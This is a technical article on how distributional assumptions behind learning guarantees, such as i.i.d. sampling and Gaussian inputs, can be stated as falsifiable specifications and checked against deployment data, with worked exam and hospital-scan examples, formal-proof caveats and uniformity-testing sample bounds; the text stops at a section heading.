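# Distributional assumptions behind learning guarantees: how to state them and check them against deployment data

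## Learning guarantees and the assumptions they rest on

A learning guarantee is a proved statement in statistical learning theory about how well a learning algorithm, or a prediction rule it has produced, will perform on new data. A typical guarantee has the form "if the data are generated in a certain way, then with high probability the error is at most a certain amount." The proof does not show that the condition holds, so whoever applies the guarantee has to judge whether it does. Conditions on the process that generates the data are called distributional assumptions, and a user can observe that process only through the examples it produces.

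Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, introduces the setting with a teacher who wants to predict which students will pass this year's final exam. The teacher has last year's grades on five homework assignments and a record of who passed. Each student is an *example*, made up of an *input* x (the five grades) and a *label* y (pass or fail). A learning algorithm takes last year's examples and returns a rule h that predicts a label for any input. One simple kind of rule, a *halfspace*, gives each assignment a weight and predicts a pass when the weighted sum of the grades exceeds a threshold. Geometrically, it divides the five-dimensional space of possible grades with a flat boundary and predicts a pass on one side and a fail on the other. A *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice for classification, zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong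 prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss over a group of students is the error rate.

Learning theory treats examples as random draws from a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), so that its guarantees can cover students nobody has seen yet. The *input distribution*, or marginal, is the distribution of x alone (here, the grades without the exam results). Training examples come from the *training distribution*, and the cases on which people will use the rule come from the *deployment distribution*. In the standard protocol, these two distributions are the same. The algorithm receives examples that are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is an independent draw from one fixed P. It returns a rule h, and then new cases arrive from the same P with their labels hidden. The teacher cares about the expected loss of h under P, written L(h), but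 can only estimate it because P is unknown.

### A guarantee for 10,000 test cases

Suppose the course is very large, and the teacher kept n = 10,000 of last year's students out of training entirely. The finished rule makes 800 mistakes on these students, a measured error of 8%. How far can that be from L(h)?

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives an answer. Take n independent quantities that all lie between 0 and 1. The probability that their average misses its expectation by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

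ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) ) ≈ 0.014 for n = 10,000.

So with probability 95% the measured rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, and the teacher can report an error between 6.6% and 9.4%. The 95% is a probability over random draws of the test sample. Seldin stresses that L(h) itself is a fixed number.

The proof is short enough to show where each assumption does its work. Write Zᵢ for the loss on test case i and L for its expectation. Pick a positive number λ and consider exp(λ·Σ(Zᵢ − L)), which is large exactly when the total loss runs far above what it should be. Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches c with probability at most m/c, then bounds the chance of an overshoot of nε by

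E[ exp(λ·Σ(Zᵢ − L)) ] / exp(λnε).

The next step uses *independence*. The exponential of a sum is a product, and for independent quantities the expectation of a product equals the product of the expectations. The numerator therefore splits into n factors, one per student. Without independence the split fails, and the guarantee itself can be false, because the average of dependent variables may never settle near its expectation. In a milder case, the 10,000 students sit in 100 sections of 100, taught so differently that the rule is wrong about everyone in a section or about no one. The teacher then has only 100 independent observations, and the correct margin is 0.136, ten times wider than with 10,000 independent observations.

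*Boundedness* limits the size of each factor. For any quantity confined to an interval of length 1, the factor is at most exp(λ²/8), so the whole bound is exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). Choosing λ = 4ε minimizes this and gives exp(−2nε²). Covering undershoots by the same argument doubles the bound. Zero-one loss is bounded by definition, so no data could violate this assumption. For other losses, a wide range can make the guarantee loose, because the margin of error grows in proportion to the range. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000. With those losses, the same inequality applied to 10,000 test cases determines the average cost per decision only to within about 41,000 kroner, twenty times the cost of a false alarm.

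Hoeffding's inequality relates the average test loss to the expected test loss, even if the test cases don't share a distribution. Treating the expected test loss as the error rate on this year's students requires a separate assumption, that the test cases come from the same distribution as the future ones. The derivation doesn't use this assumption, so if it is false, the result still holds for last year's students but may not hold for this year's.

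How much a mismatch can raise the error rate depends on its size. The strictest common measure of size is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. "The rule is wrong about this student" is an event, so if the two years' distributions over grades and results are at total variation distance 0.05, this year's error rate can exceed last year's by up to 5 percentage points, and the teacher's upper limit rises from 9.4% to 14.4%. However, the teacher isn't given this distance. Using the rule can also create the mismatch. Seldin mentions forecasts of congestion on a network link, which are no longer true once operators reroute traffic in response.

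The teacher must also fix the rule before anyone looks at the test cases, since a rule picked because it did well on them will look better than it is. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) includes this condition in its version of the theorem by requiring test data independent of the training data. If the teacher breaks the condition, the bound can still be corrected. For example, if the teacher tried 1,000 rules on the same 10,000 students and kept the best, a bound that covers all 1,000 at once replaces ln(2/0.05) with ln(2,000/0.05), and the margin widens from 0.014 to 0.023. The increase is small, but the correction requires a count of the rules tried. Usually nobody has kept one for public datasets, where many research groups test many methods and publish the best, and Seldin considers many of the popular datasets heavily overfitted.

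These conditions differ in how they can be challenged. The zero-one loss is bounded by definition. Data can sometimes refute independence, for instance when errors cluster by section. No deployment data exist on the day of the test, so the claim that the deployment year will resemble last year has to rest on an argument about how the teacher collected the examples and who the rule will be used for. Grades from the deployment year can contradict that claim only later.

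### Guarantees for every distribution, and for one

The calculation did not depend on the shape of P. The margin would be 0.014 whether grades followed a bell curve or piled up at 0 and 100. Guarantees like this are called *distribution-free*. The name is a little misleading, because the data must still be i.i.d. and the deployment distribution must still match P.

Distribution-free guarantees exist for learning a rule as well as for testing one. The natural target is *agnostic learning*, a model that *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) credits to Haussler and to Kearns, Schapire and Sellie. It involves no assumption that any rule in the chosen class is perfect, or that the labels follow any pattern at all. The learner only has to compete with the best rule available. If opt is the lowest error rate that any halfspace achieves under P, then an agnostic learner for halfspaces must,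 with high probability, return a rule h with

error(h) ≤ opt + ε,

where ε is the *excess error*. As far as the amount of data goes, this is easy. A number of i.i.d. examples roughly proportional to the dimension is enough to ensure that the halfspace with the fewest mistakes on the sample is also close to the best on P, whatever P is.

The difficulty is finding that halfspace. When some labels are noisy, there may be no boundary that separates passes from fails, and the algorithm must search for the one that misclassifies the fewest examples. Researchers believe that no efficient method exists for arbitrary inputs. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, derives this hardness from the assumed hardness of certain lattice problems, such as approximating the shortest vector in a lattice. The result covers learners whose output need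 not itself be a halfspace. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) shows that even *weak* learning, which asks only for a slight edge over guessing, is hard in this setting. These results are conditional, and a fast algorithm for the lattice problems would remove the basis for Tiegel's. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022), knew of no algorithm for the learning problem whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in the dimension.

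A *distribution-specific* guarantee fixes the input distribution in advance, usually as the standard Gaussian, but leaves the labels unrestricted. Under the definition in *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026), a learner given independent samples must succeed for every joint distribution of inputs and labels whose input marginal is the fixed distribution. Agnostic learning of halfspaces under Gaussian inputs in dimension d takes time d^O(1/ε²). *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) traces this bound to work from 2008, which had 1/ε⁴ in the exponent, and an improvement in 2010.

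The algorithm behind these bounds is polynomial regression. It fits a polynomial of degree k to the labels instead of searching over halfspaces, choosing the coefficients that minimize the average absolute error. This is a linear program, solvable in time about d^k. A cutoff then turns the polynomial's values back into labels. The method works if every halfspace has some degree-k polynomial close to it on average over the input distribution, which is why the bounds assume Gaussian inputs. Because a polynomial is continuous, it fits badly near the halfspace's boundary, where the label changes abruptly. It also fits badly far from the origin, where it grows without bound. Gaussian inputs rarely fall in either region, but an arbitrary distribution could put all its examples there.

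For Gaussian inputs, a polynomial degree of order 1/ε² is sufficient and necessary. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer, 2026) describes polynomial regression as the standard and de facto only choice for efficient agnostic learning under distributional assumptions. Polynomial regression is also essentially optimal among statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. Tiegel proves nearly the same lower bound for all algorithms, again assuming that the lattice problems are hard.

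"Efficient" here means that the running time is polynomial in d for each fixed ε, but at ε = 0.1 the exponent is already of order 100. Ignoring constants, d^100 is smaller than 2^d only when d exceeds about 1,000. A weaker error guarantee requires much less computation. Racca and colleagues note that, under Gaussian inputs, an error of at most a constant times opt, plus ε, is attainable in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

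Theorists accept the assumption because without it they often have no guarantee. For halfspaces, the obstacle is computing time. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan point out that no finite number of examples suffices for agnostic learning of convex sets (regions without dents or holes) with no assumption on the inputs, whereas an algorithm exists for Gaussian inputs, though it is slow. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single example may affect the output, can also make an assumption necessary. According to Racca and colleagues, halfspaces over all of d-dimensional space cannot be learned privately in this sense without a condition on the inputs, even when the labels contain no noise.

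### Not knowing that a guarantee has lapsed

If the Gaussian assumption is wrong and the learner does badly, a test set of 10,000 fresh cases will show the learner's error but not how that error compares with opt. The agnostic guarantee concerns that comparison, so having a test set does not make the wrong assumption harmless. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, call this a major and often overlooked issue with the agnostic model.

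Suppose the teacher's learner has a guarantee of ε = 0.05 for Gaussian inputs, and its rule is wrong about 30% of the test students. If the grades are Gaussian, no halfspace has an error rate much below 25%, and the teacher can reasonably conclude that homework is a poor guide to the exam. If the grades are not Gaussian, the same test result could occur even though some other halfspace is wrong about only 2% of students.

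A user can sometimes make the assumption true by generating inputs from the required distribution and then asking for their labels, an option Rubinfeld and Vasilyan mention. The teacher cannot generate students with prescribed grades, and in most applications the user has to work with whatever examples are available. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan propose designing the learner together with a test of its assumption, so that a user can rely on the result whenever the data pass. The test checks the shape of the input distribution, but it assumes that the examples are i.i.d. and leaves open whether next year's students will resemble last year's. For each of these assumptions, the practical question is how a user would find out that it is false.

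## Turning an assumption into a specification that data can refute

A user can find out that an assumption is false only if the assumption rules something out. "The deployment data resemble the training data" rules out very little, because any two datasets are alike in some respects. A *specification* states an assumption precisely enough that some possible data would contradict it. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) defines how such statements connect a proof to the system it is supposed to cover. The paper is about cyber-physical systems (software-controlled machines such as cars and drones), but its definitions apply to any learned rule.

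### Abstract and operational guarantees

The definitions involve a model m, the offline material x used to design or check it, a real system w, and the environment e in which that system runs. In the exam example, m is the finished rule and x is the record of last year's 10,000 test students. The system w is the software and school routine that collect grades and issue predictions, and e is this year's students and their exam.

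An *abstract guarantee*, written Ĝ, is a property of m and x alone. Mathematicians can establish it without looking at any particular school. An *operational guarantee*, G, is a falsifiable statement about w and e, such as "the rule is wrong about at most 9.4% of this year's students." An *assumption*, A, is a predicate over the whole configuration u = (w, e, m, x), and it must be both satisfiable and falsifiable, so that some configurations make it true and others make it false. Li and colleagues connect the three with one implication, in which ⊨ means "satisfies":

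(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

If the model and its offline data satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the model, data, real system and environment together satisfy the assumption, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee in its environment. One assumption that involves all four elements is "no distribution shift", which means that the observations the real system produces in its environment follow the same distribution as the offline data behind the model.

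If A is false, G may still be true, since a rule can do well on a new population for reasons that nobody has proved. Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, but their formula makes it a sufficient one, given Ĝ. An alarm that signals evidence against A therefore removes the reason for believing G, but does not show that the system is failing.

Data can refute a distributional assumption only at some risk of error, because we observe samples and not the distribution itself. Almost any sample of 10,000 cases could have come from almost any distribution, even if the probability is tiny. The specification therefore has to include the condition, the test and the test's error rate.

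### What 104 papers state about their assumptions

Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance to see which assumptions researchers write down. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, leaving out statements too vague to violate, such as an assumption that the environment behaves reasonably. They then tried to formalize each assumption and recorded which of 21 language features it needed. The features include arithmetic, quantifiers, temporal operators and probability distributions.

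Just over half of the survey's labels (53.8%) concern modeling, which covers the choice of a mathematical representation and its fidelity to the real system. Sensing and perception together make up 8.5%. Perception has a smaller share among the assumptions behind safety guarantees than among those behind feasibility or performance guarantees, although missing an obstacle can clearly make a vehicle unsafe. For contrast, the survey mentions a controller whose safety proof requires that at most k measurements are missing in every window of m, a condition that anyone with the sensor log can check.

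Papers rarely state explicit assumptions about neural networks, whatever type of guarantee they give. The few they do state usually describe a property imposed in training, such as a limit on how fast the output changes with the input. Most papers treat the network like any other smooth function, so when a guarantee fails, a reader cannot tell whether the network caused the failure.

Probabilistic language is also rare. Probability, distributions and statistics account for 14.1% of the 2,299 uses of language features, and distributions alone for 4.0%. Authors often replace a random disturbance with a fixed bound on its size. The bound is convenient because one reading outside it refutes the assumption, but it doesn't specify how probable such a reading is.

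The survey covers published papers, and engineers may state more in unpublished documents, where conference page limits don't apply. Li and colleagues assigned labels by hand and warn that they may have put some assumptions about sensing or neural networks under their broad abstraction label. Their count of language features doesn't depend on that label, so the shortage of probabilistic statements is the firmer finding.

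Their remedy is a template that separates two sources of chance:

Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the process that collected the offline data, and Ω is what happens in operation. In the exam example, δ = 0.05 is the risk that last year's test sample was misleading, and α = 0.094 is the share of new students the rule may get wrong. A larger test sample would reduce the risk of being misled, but it would not change how many mistakes the rule makes.

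### Ten assumptions behind an automatic gearbox

NASA's *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) is an early attempt to list every assumption behind a learned system. Its toy example is automatic gearbox software that learns by trial and error. The software observes the car's speed, the engine speed and the current gear, and it can shift up, shift down or stay in the same gear. It earns a large reward for reaching 30 meters per second quickly and a penalty for any action that would break the gearbox.

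They divide assumptions into those about the environment, the platform (the other components), the data and the algorithm. When an assumption of one kind fails, it can cause another kind to fail. For instance, a sensor may have its rated accuracy only within a certain temperature range. On a very cold day its readings become noisy, the noise enters the training data, and the algorithm may fail to converge.

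The table lists their ten assumptions, slightly shortened. The last column, which is an addition to their list, gives an observation that would count against each assumption.

| Kind | Assumption | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | No slopes steeper than 20% | One accelerometer reading from a steeper slope |
| Environment | The car only moves forward | One negative speed reading |
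| Platform | Engine and gearbox work as expected | Nothing, until someone defines "as expected" |
| Platform | The engine can handle 1,000 to 6,000 RPM | Engine damage within that range |
| Platform | Sensors are accurate to ±5% | A reading more than 5% away from a reference instrument |
| Platform | Sensors do not fail | A dead sensor, if the software can recognize one |
| Algorithm | Learning converges | No finite run; recent rewards only give an estimate |
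| Data | Similar inputs have similar outputs ("proximity") | Two close inputs with distant outputs, once "close" has a number |
| Data | The underlying relation is smooth | No finite set of exact readings |
| Data | No adversary interferes | Signs of tampering, which ordinary readings may not show |

Smoothness is the clearest example of an assumption that fails as a specification. Van Wesel and Goodloe define a smooth function as one with derivatives of all orders everywhere. Some such function passes through any finite set of points with distinct inputs, so no such set can refute the assumption. A limit on the slope between neighboring readings would be a weaker mathematical condition in some ways, but data could contradict it.

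Van Wesel and Goodloe also judge how hard each kind of assumption is to check. Environmental conditions are usually easy to measure. Among the properties of data, they call variable ranges and skewness (a lopsided distribution) easier to verify, and independence, identical distribution and proximity difficult, even offline with the whole dataset. During operation, a monitor can readily compare a single input with fixed bounds, but it can only keep a running estimate of a statistical property because future data are not yet available.

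Their list leaves out the i.i.d. assumption, although elsewhere they call it the most common assumption about training data and say it is always invalid to some degree, since deployment data rarely have exactly the training distribution. Their plan for keeping the engine below 6,000 RPM also depends on it. The plan predicts the effect of each gear shift with a model of the car learned during training, and they note that it relies heavily on the training environment being representative of deployment. If the two distributions are never exactly equal, a test for equality will always reject given enough data, so a useful specification has to state how much difference is acceptable.

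### A specification for the 10,000-case guarantee

Medical scans illustrate what such a specification must settle, because one patient can have many scans. Suppose four hospitals plan to use a rule that sorts chest scans into urgent and non-urgent. Its classification differs from that of a panel of radiologists on 800 of 10,000 test cases, so the measured error is 8%. The same Hoeffding calculation as for the exam rule gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points. The hospitals want to claim an error rate for the first half of 2027, and they write down what the claim assumes.

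| Clause | Specification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and loss | One version of the rule, frozen before the draw of test patients. The loss is 1 if it disagrees with the panel and 0 otherwise. | Construction |
| Unit of sampling | The patient, not the scan. For each patient, one scan picked at random. | Construction |
| Population | All adults sent for a chest scan at the four hospitals, as listed in a shared register. | Argument that the register is complete |
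| Period | Test patients from 2026. The claim covers January to June 2027. | Definition |
| Sample sizes | 10,000 patients drawn at random from the 2026 register, and 2,500 from the January 2027 register for an audit. | Construction |
| Permitted distributions | Any distribution in 2026. In each month of the 2027 period, any distribution within the tolerance. | See next clause |
| Distance and tolerance | The rise since 2026 in the probability that the rule is wrong about a random patient, at most 2 percentage points. | Test for January, argument for later months |
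| Test | The panel reads the audit scans. An alarm follows if the audit error exceeds the 2026 test error by more than 4.7 points. | Calculation |
| False-alarm rate | At most 5% if the tolerance holds. | Theorem |
| Response to an alarm | Withdraw the claim, send all scans to radiologists, and draw a new test sample from current patients. No repeat of the audit to get a better result. | Commitment |

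With 95% confidence, the error rate in 2026 was at most 9.4%. The operational guarantee is that, if the tolerance holds, the error rate in each month of the 2027 period is at most 11.4%. This guarantee is most useful in the first weeks of 2027, before the panel has read any of the new scans.

The unit of sampling matters for the same reason that class sections matter in the exam example. If the 10,000 test cases were five scans each from 2,000 patients, the correct margin could be 3.0 points instead of 1.4. Sampling patients avoids the problem but changes what the error rate means, because a patient with ten scans counts as much as a patient with one.

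The distance covers only the event "the rule is wrong about this patient," which is all the claim requires. Total variation distance would cover every event, including many unrelated to the rule's mistakes, such as a patient being born on a Tuesday.

The threshold of 4.7 points is the tolerance plus an allowance for chance in both samples. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the difference between two independent averages, and with a 5% false-alarm rate it gives an allowance of

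√( (ln 20 / 2) · (1/10,000 + 1/2,500) ) ≈ 0.027.

The audit therefore raises an alarm if its measured error is above 12.7%. By the same calculation, it has a 95% chance of raising one only if the error rate has risen by about 7.5 points, so it could easily miss a rise of 4 points, which would violate the specification. Hoeffding's inequality allows for error rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest, so a test that took account of the lower rate here would detect smaller increases. Even with that test, passing the audit would not prove that the tolerance holds.

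Boundedness is true by construction, as with the exam rule, and so is independence, because the patients are drawn at random. This works even if the patients come in clusters, for example because one hospital has a faulty scanner, since the draw takes patients from the whole register regardless of cluster. (Draws without replacement are not strictly independent, but Hoeffding showed in the same 1963 paper that his inequality holds for them too.) If the hospitals had used whichever 10,000 scans they found in an archive, they would have to use how the archive was put together to argue that the scans are independent.

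Clusters can still affect the comparison between years. If the hospital with the faulty scanner takes on more patients in 2027, the error rate may rise even though both samples were random. The January audit could reveal this. No audit covers February to June, so for those months the hospitals must rely on what they know about scanner purchases, referral rules and staffing, and assume that the panel keeps to the same standard. If they plan to replace a scanner in March, that plan weakens the argument before any data arrive. The population and period clauses resemble an operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions under which a system is meant to work.

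### What proof assistants add

The specification relies on Hoeffding's inequality, and a published theorem can depend on unstated conditions. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and rejects the proof if a step needs a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't list. Coq (now called Rocq) and Lean are two widely used proof assistants.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) surveys the machine-checked theorems about learning. In 2019 Bagnall and Stewart proved a bound in Coq for any finite class of rules and applied it to small neural networks. It gives no guarantee for infinite classes. The bound covers a rule's accuracy on its own training data, so the correction that the teacher needed for 1,000 rules has to extend to every rule that training could have produced.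 If a network's weights take up 10,000 bits, there are at most 2^10,000 possible networks, and a margin of 5 points requires about 1.4 million examples.

Sonoda and colleagues proved a theorem in Lean that covers many infinite classes. It replaces the number of rules with *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the data. Let f_i be the loss of rule i, and let UD be the largest gap, over all rules in the class, between average loss on the sample and expected loss. If R is the Rademacher complexity and n the number of examples, the theorem states that

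Pr( UD ≥ 2R + ε ) ≤ exp( −ε²n / (2b²) ).

Boundedness is an explicit hypothesis, `∀ i x, |f i x| ≤ b`, which means that for every rule i and every data point x, the loss must lie between −b and b. Anyone who applies the theorem must supply b and prove that this bound holds. For zero-one loss, b = 1 works. For a loss measured in money, they must prove that the amount has an upper limit.

Independence is harder to find because it is not a named hypothesis. The theorem uses the probability of a sample under μⁿ, the product of n copies of one distribution μ, so the draws are automatically i.i.d. Sonoda and colleagues chose this form because it made the theorems simpler to state. McDiarmid's inequality, another result they needed, allows the variables to have different distributions and includes independence as an explicit condition. A user who checks only the main theorem's named hypotheses will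 therefore miss that assumption, which is perhaps the one real data are most likely to violate. In a hospital, independence holds only if someone drew the sample properly.

*Measurability* is the condition that the relevant events have probabilities. In the Lean theorem, it appears as `∀ i, Measurable (f i)`, along with a similar condition on the data. The largest gap over an uncountable class can fail to be measurable even if each rule's loss is measurable, so the theorem also requires either a countable class or a class whose losses vary continuously over a suitable parameter space. Sonoda and colleagues could not find all these conditions stated together in the standard texts.

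Measurability was a problem even in a very simple case. In *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2019) used Lean to check a textbook "probably approximately correct" (PAC) result, the standard form of learning guarantee, for rules that compare one number with a threshold. According to Sonoda and colleagues, textbooks often assume without proof that the learner's choice of a rule is measurable, and the formal version had to prove it.

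The condition matters in theory. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) proves that, without it, a learner can fit every training set perfectly, choose from a class so simple that no two points can be labeled in all four possible ways, and still have no PAC guarantee. An earlier example of this kind depended on the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom about infinite sets, but the new one uses only the usual axioms of mathematics. On a computer, however, inputs and parameters have a fixed number of bits, so there are finitely many of them and every function is measurable, which means the hospitals meet the condition automatically.

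AI has made formalizing proofs much faster. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, produced about 30,000 lines of Lean in roughly 500 hours of supervised work, with people planning the proofs and AI agents writing them. Their Lean version of one inequality about Gaussian variables includes assumptions missing from the informal statement. The informal statement requires a continuously differentiable function and one finite expectation. The Lean statement also requires that the function and its derivatives have finite mean squares, and that the expression g² log g² has a finite integral.

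Readers of a formal proof need to know exactly what it covers. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) reports that its Lean code omits an extension added later, and that its lower bound assumes one lemma without proof, except in a special case that Lean checks in full. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) reports checking its results with Comparator, a tool for judging Lean proofs. The paper calls Comparator the strictest standard for formalizations written with AI help.

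In the notation of Li and colleagues, all of this work strengthens Ĝ, but a checked proof gives no evidence about whether real data satisfy A. If the hospitals had sampled scans instead of patients, Lean would accept the same theorem, but the margin of 1.4 points would be wrong.

### Combining evidence about several assumptions

Many systems depend on several assumptions at once, with separate and imperfect evidence about each. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose writing down first how the guarantee depends on them. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof that it does so safely uses six assumptions:

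- A1: the vehicle is in a state from which the verification succeeded.
- A2: it responds to commands as its model predicts.
- A3: the error in the measured distance to an obstacle is within a bound.
- A4: the errors in its measured distance and heading relative to the pipeline are within bounds.
- A5: the detector misses no obstacles.
- A6: the detector reports no obstacles that aren't there.

Requiring all six at every moment would be too strict. When the detector reports no obstacle, A3 and A6 have no bearing on what the vehicle does, and when it reports one, A5 is irrelevant. The condition for safety is therefore

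(no detection ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (detection ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6).

The paper's formula swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the explanation next to it. A monitor built from that formula would check for false alarms when there was no alarm, and would not check for missed obstacles.

The next step is to build a monitor for each assumption. The monitor uses the observations so far to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, called its *confidence*. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) require these estimates to be *calibrated*, meaning that when a monitor outputs 0.8, its assumption should hold about 80% of the time. They adjust each monitor using data that record whether its assumption held, then combine the outputs. If safety requires two assumptions with confidences M₁ and M₂, the simplest combination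 is the product M₁M₂.

The product of the monitors' confidences is the exact probability that all the assumptions hold if the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent. Two assumptions with confidence 0.9 each give 0.81. Without independence, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, so the product is still close. With ten assumptions at 0.95 each, the product is 0.60, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

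Shared causes matter most when a system relies on redundancy. Suppose the vehicle is safe if at least one of two sensors works, and each works with probability 0.9. If they fail independently, the probability that at least one works is 0.99. If they fail only together, for example in murky water, it is 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless violations share a cause. This is right for redundant sensors. But if safety requires two assumptions to hold together, a shared cause of violations means that the product of their probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold, which is an error on the safe side.

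Ruchkin and colleagues prove bounds on the error of the combined confidence for two assumptions. The bounds require, among other things, that the assumptions are independent given the combined confidence. If the two monitors are off by at most e₁ and e₂ respectively, and the combined confidence x is larger than both errors, then both assumptions hold with probability at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). This guarantee can be weak. In a test on a simulated car that has to get up a hill, the largest measured errors of the two monitors were about 0.16 and 0.32, so a combined confidence of 0.8 guarantees a probability of only about 0.31.

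Because the assumptions together imply safety, safety is at least as probable as the assumptions all holding. So if a monitor doesn't overestimate the probability that the assumptions all hold, its estimate doesn't overstate the probability of safety either. It may understate it, since a system can stay safe after an assumption fails. In the experiments, the car stayed safe in 18% of the cases where an assumption failed, and a simulated underwater vehicle did in 6%.

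The product of the two monitors' confidences predicted safety better than either monitor alone. A common score for this is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the car, the product scored 0.78, and the separate monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67. For the underwater vehicle, the product scored 0.82, and the separate monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66. However, in its worst range of values, the product overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points in both experiments.

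The hospitals could not use their audit results directly in this method. A 5% false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm if the tolerance holds, whereas the method requires the probability that the tolerance holds given that no alarm sounded. To calibrate their monitors, Ruchkin and colleagues used 2,002 runs of the simulated car and 194 of the simulated vehicle, and they could tell whether the assumptions held in each run. The hospitals are auditing a single year, 2027, and have no collection of comparable years in which they know whether the tolerance held. Even with such a collection, the calibration would carry over to a new year only if that year resembled the earlier ones, so the monitors would require their own "no distribution shift" assumption.

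## Why the assumed input distribution cannot usually be tested directly

The Gaussian assumption behind efficient halfspace learners is hard to test directly, even though it specifies the input distribution exactly. Before using the learner, we could compare a sample of inputs with the Gaussian, but detecting every possible difference takes an impossible amount of data once there are more than a few dozen features. If the features are real numbers, no finite amount is enough.

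### Identity testing

Computer scientists call this kind of check *identity testing*. The tester has a full description of a reference distribution P_ref and receives independent draws from an unknown distribution P. With high probability, it must

- accept if P = P_ref (completeness), and
- reject if the total variation distance between P and P_ref is more than ε (soundness).

If P differs from P_ref by less than ε, either answer counts as correct.

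Canonne (2023), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, explains why researchers usually measure the difference by total variation. Data that pass such a test are nearly as good as data from P_ref for any algorithm, because total variation limits how much the probability of any event can differ, and no processing of the data can increase it. This guarantee weakens as the dataset grows because ε refers to a single draw. For N draws the distance can be up to N times as large, so a learner that uses a million examples has the full guarantee only if ε is far below one in a million.

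The standard example has n yes-or-no features and a uniform reference distribution, so each of the k = 2^n possible inputs is equally likely and each feature is an independent fair coin flip. Canonne shows that any test for uniformity can be converted into a test for any other known distribution on k points, with essentially the same number of samples.

One way to test uniformity is to count *collisions*, which are pairs of identical draws. Two draws from the uniform distribution collide with probability 1/k, the lowest value possible. If P is more than ε from uniform, the probability is above (1 + 4ε²)/k, which at ε = 0.1 is an excess of 4%. A sample of m draws contains about m²/2 pairs, so a uniform P produces about m²/(2k) collisions. A count that averages C varies by about √C through chance alone, so an excess of 4% stands out only if C is well above 625, and m must then be well above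 35√k. For general ε, the same reasoning gives a sample size of order

√k/ε² = 2^(n/2)/ε².

Goldreich and Ron proposed this test in 2000, but their proof required √k/ε⁴ samples. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) proved that √k/ε² samples are enough. No test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

With k possible inputs, the test needs on the order of √k/ε² samples, far fewer than the k/ε² needed to learn P itself to within ε. For 100 binary features and ε = 0.1, that is still about 10^17 samples, which would take more than 3,000 years to collect at a million per second. This count omits the constant factor, which is 64 in Canonne's proof for a test that is right two times in three. If the reference distribution is also known only through samples, the requirement rises to roughly 10^21.

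### The birthday argument

No test can avoid the factor 2^(n/2). Suppose that P is uniform over a randomly chosen half of the 2^100 possible inputs. Its total variation distance from the uniform distribution over all inputs is 0.5, which is large. But until some input appears twice, the data are a list of different inputs in random order, and such a list is equally likely under either distribution, so only repeats can help a test distinguish the two.

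Repeats become likely when the number of draws is around the square root of the number of possibilities. This is why a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday, although there are 365 possible birthdays. With 2^100 possible inputs, the square root is 2^50, or about 10^15. A trillion examples would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing a repeat, so they would almost certainly not reveal that half of all possible inputs never occur.

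Paninski's *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* explains the factor 1/ε² with a subtler example. The example starts from the uniform distribution and groups the possible inputs in pairs. In each pair, a coin flip decides which input becomes 20% more likely and which becomes 20% less likely. The resulting distribution is at total variation distance 0.1 from uniform. One draw from a pair gives no evidence of the change, because either input could be the more likely one. Two draws from the same pair give a little evidence, because they are the same input with probability 52% instead of 50%. Distinguishing 52% from 50% takes at least several hundred cases of two draws from the same pair, and a sample contains that many only if it is some tens of times larger than √k. Halving ε cuts the difference from 2 percentage points to 0.5, so the test needs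 sixteen times as many of these cases and four times as many draws.

### No finite sample is enough for a Gaussian

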